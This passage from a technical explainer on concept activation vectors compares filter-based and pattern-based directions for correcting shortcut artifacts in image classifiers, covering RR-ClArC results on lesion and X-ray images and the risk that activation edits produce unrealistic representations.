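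Their CAVs were the weights of linear classifiers, so they were filters. Pahde and colleagues tested whether pattern-CAVs work better, using a later method called RR-ClArC. It changes the network instead of its activations by training it further with the penalty

$$\big(\nabla h(a)^\top v\big)^2$$

where $h(a)$ is the network's output for the activations $a$ and $v$ is the CAV. The penalty makes the output insensitive to small steps along $v$.

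A two-dimensional example shows why the choice of direction matters. Suppose the artifact's encoding direction is $(1, 0)$ and its filter is $(1, -1)$. A class vector of $(1, 1)$ is perpendicular to the filter, so a penalty based on the filter is zero, even though each unit of the artifact adds 1 to the class logit. A penalty based on the encoding direction would remove this effect.

Pahde and colleagues used the skin lesion images with a printed timestamp and the hand X-rays with increased brightness. The table shows accuracy on test sets in which every image had the artifact. The filter-CAVs come from support vector machines.

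| Network and images | Uncorrected | Filter-CAV | Pattern-CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, lesions | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| VGG16, X-rays | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| ResNet18, lesions | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18, X-rays | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet-B0, lesions | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0, X-rays | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

Pattern-CAVs did better in five of the six cases, by as much as 33 points. The exception was ResNet18 on X-rays. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals may be correlated with the artifact's direction in that case. This is the weakness of pattern-CAVs described earlier, and signal vectors also have it when concepts vary together.

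On the X-rays, the filters raised accuracy by 20 points for VGG16 and 25 for ResNet18, whereas they were useless in the chess experiment. Further training can adapt the whole network, which may make up for a poor direction, but a fixed edit can't. So the chess result probably overstates how badly filters do in general.

Pattern-CAVs sometimes lowered accuracy on clean images. For ResNet18 on lesions, accuracy without the timestamp fell from 0.84 to 0.76, and for EfficientNet-B0 on X-rays it fell from 0.79 to 0.74. But in VGG16, the filter-CAV lowered accuracy on clean X-rays from 0.78 to 0.69, while the pattern-CAV left it unchanged.

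The evidence for natural artifacts is weaker. Pahde and colleagues pasted band-aids cut from lesion images onto other images. ResNet18's accuracy on these images was 0.79 with or without correction, and the pattern-CAV lowered EfficientNet-B0's from 0.82 to 0.79. Neither network relied on band-aids much, so there was little to correct. For VGG16, the share of the heat map that fell on the band-aid dropped from 0.51 to 0.31 with the pattern-CAV and to 0.46 with the filter-CAV. This is less convincing evidence than a gain in accuracy, because the share measures what a heat-map method attributes to the band-aid.

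*Reactive Model Correction* (2024) addresses the problem of damage to clean images. It shows that CAVs for artifacts are strongly correlated with the directions of other concepts, so removing an artifact's direction from every image also removes useful information. It instead suppresses the direction only when the network predicts a certain class or when the image contains the artifact. The factor $m$ in the chess experiment applies the second condition to each patch, which helps explain why accuracy on unmarked pictures barely changed.

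*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared P-ClArC and RR-ClArC with other corrections under harder conditions, with little data and very strong shortcuts that were also present in the validation images used to choose settings. Methods based on explanations, including the two ClArC methods, generally did better than two established methods that rebalance training towards neglected groups of images. The most consistent method was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which doesn't use concept directions. It generates slightly altered images that change the network's prediction and adds them to the training data.

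Delzer and Bender identify two practical obstacles that matter for concept directions. Most of the methods require labels that show which images contain the artifact. When SpRAy rather than a person supplied these labels, it struggled with complex features and very rare groups. Direction pairs could help, since EDDP-C found the chess watermark without such labels, but nobody has shown that it can find the complex shortcuts SpRAy misses.

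The other obstacle is that settings are hard to choose when hardly any validation images break the shortcut. This affects RR-ClArC because its penalty strength has to be tuned. Pahde and colleagues searched values from $10^5$ to $5 \times 10^9$, and the best one varied widely between networks and CAVs. The chess correction has no such weight to tune, but someone still has to choose the number of directions and recognise the watermark among the detectors.

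### Activations that no picture would produce

A general objection to editing activations is that the edited vectors may be unlike any the later layers received during training, so the network's response to them may be poor evidence of how it handles real pictures.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes how edits can activate "hidden pathways", which are units, directions or circuits that stay inactive for natural inputs of a given kind. Suppose a later unit responds only when the second coordinate of a patch is above 2.5, and no real patch goes above 2. The unit doesn't affect any real prediction, but an edit that raises the coordinate to 3 activates it. The researcher would then wrongly attribute the unit's effect to the concept. The paper also describes harmless cases, so leaving the natural range doesn't by itself invalidate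 a result.

The choice of direction affects how likely this is. In the two-dimensional example, CFM with the correct signal vector moved the patch $(5, 2)$ to $(3, 2)$, another of the four patches. UFM moved it to $(4, 3)$, which contains more of the distractor than any of the four and would switch on the hidden unit.

There is a general reason for this. The filter gives the shortest route if we measure length in the usual way, but a short step can still be unusual if it goes in a direction in which real patches hardly vary. To take this into account, we can measure a move $\delta$ by $\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the patches. Among all moves that change the reading by an amount $c$, the one that minimises this measure is

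$$\delta = c\,\frac{\Sigma w}{w^\top \Sigma w}$$

This is $c$ times the covariance estimate of the encoding direction, so a signal vector gives the least unusual way to change a reading, relative to the patches used to compute the vector. In the example, the step along the filter has length 1.41 and the step along the signal vector has length 2. Measured in standard deviations, however, the filter step is longer, at 2.24 compared with 2 for the signal vector.

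This argument applies only to moderate steps in one concept at a time. It doesn't rule out impossible combinations, such as a patch full of airplane that keeps every other feature of a brick wall. It also doesn't justify the baseline for Concept Contribution Maps, which is as unlike a real image as the moved images in training, so the map explains how a photograph differs from something no photograph could produce.

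Doumanoglou and colleagues apply ReLU after the chess edit, as they do in training. This removes negative values but doesn't make the vector realistic. For example, ReLU leaves the patch $(4, 3)$ unchanged because it has no negative entries.

The random directions in the chess experiment provide better evidence. If unusual activations were enough to break the network's preference for "rook", random edits should often have improved accuracy, but nine out of ten didn't. The edit's target was also an ordinary value, the average reading of unmarked patches.

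The objection matters more for explaining predictions than for correcting them. An explanation claims to describe what the network does with real inputs, so it would be wrong if the edit worked through a hidden pathway. A correction is useful if it produces the right answers on new pictures, even if the edited activations are unusual. It still needs testing on varied pictures, because a hidden pathway might affect only some of them.

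The driveway example is therefore more open to doubt than the chess correction, because it is meant as an explanation and its targets came from the extreme ends of the range. It would be easy to repeat it with the average reading of patches that show airplanes as the target. If the prediction still changed to "runway", extreme activations couldn't be the cause.
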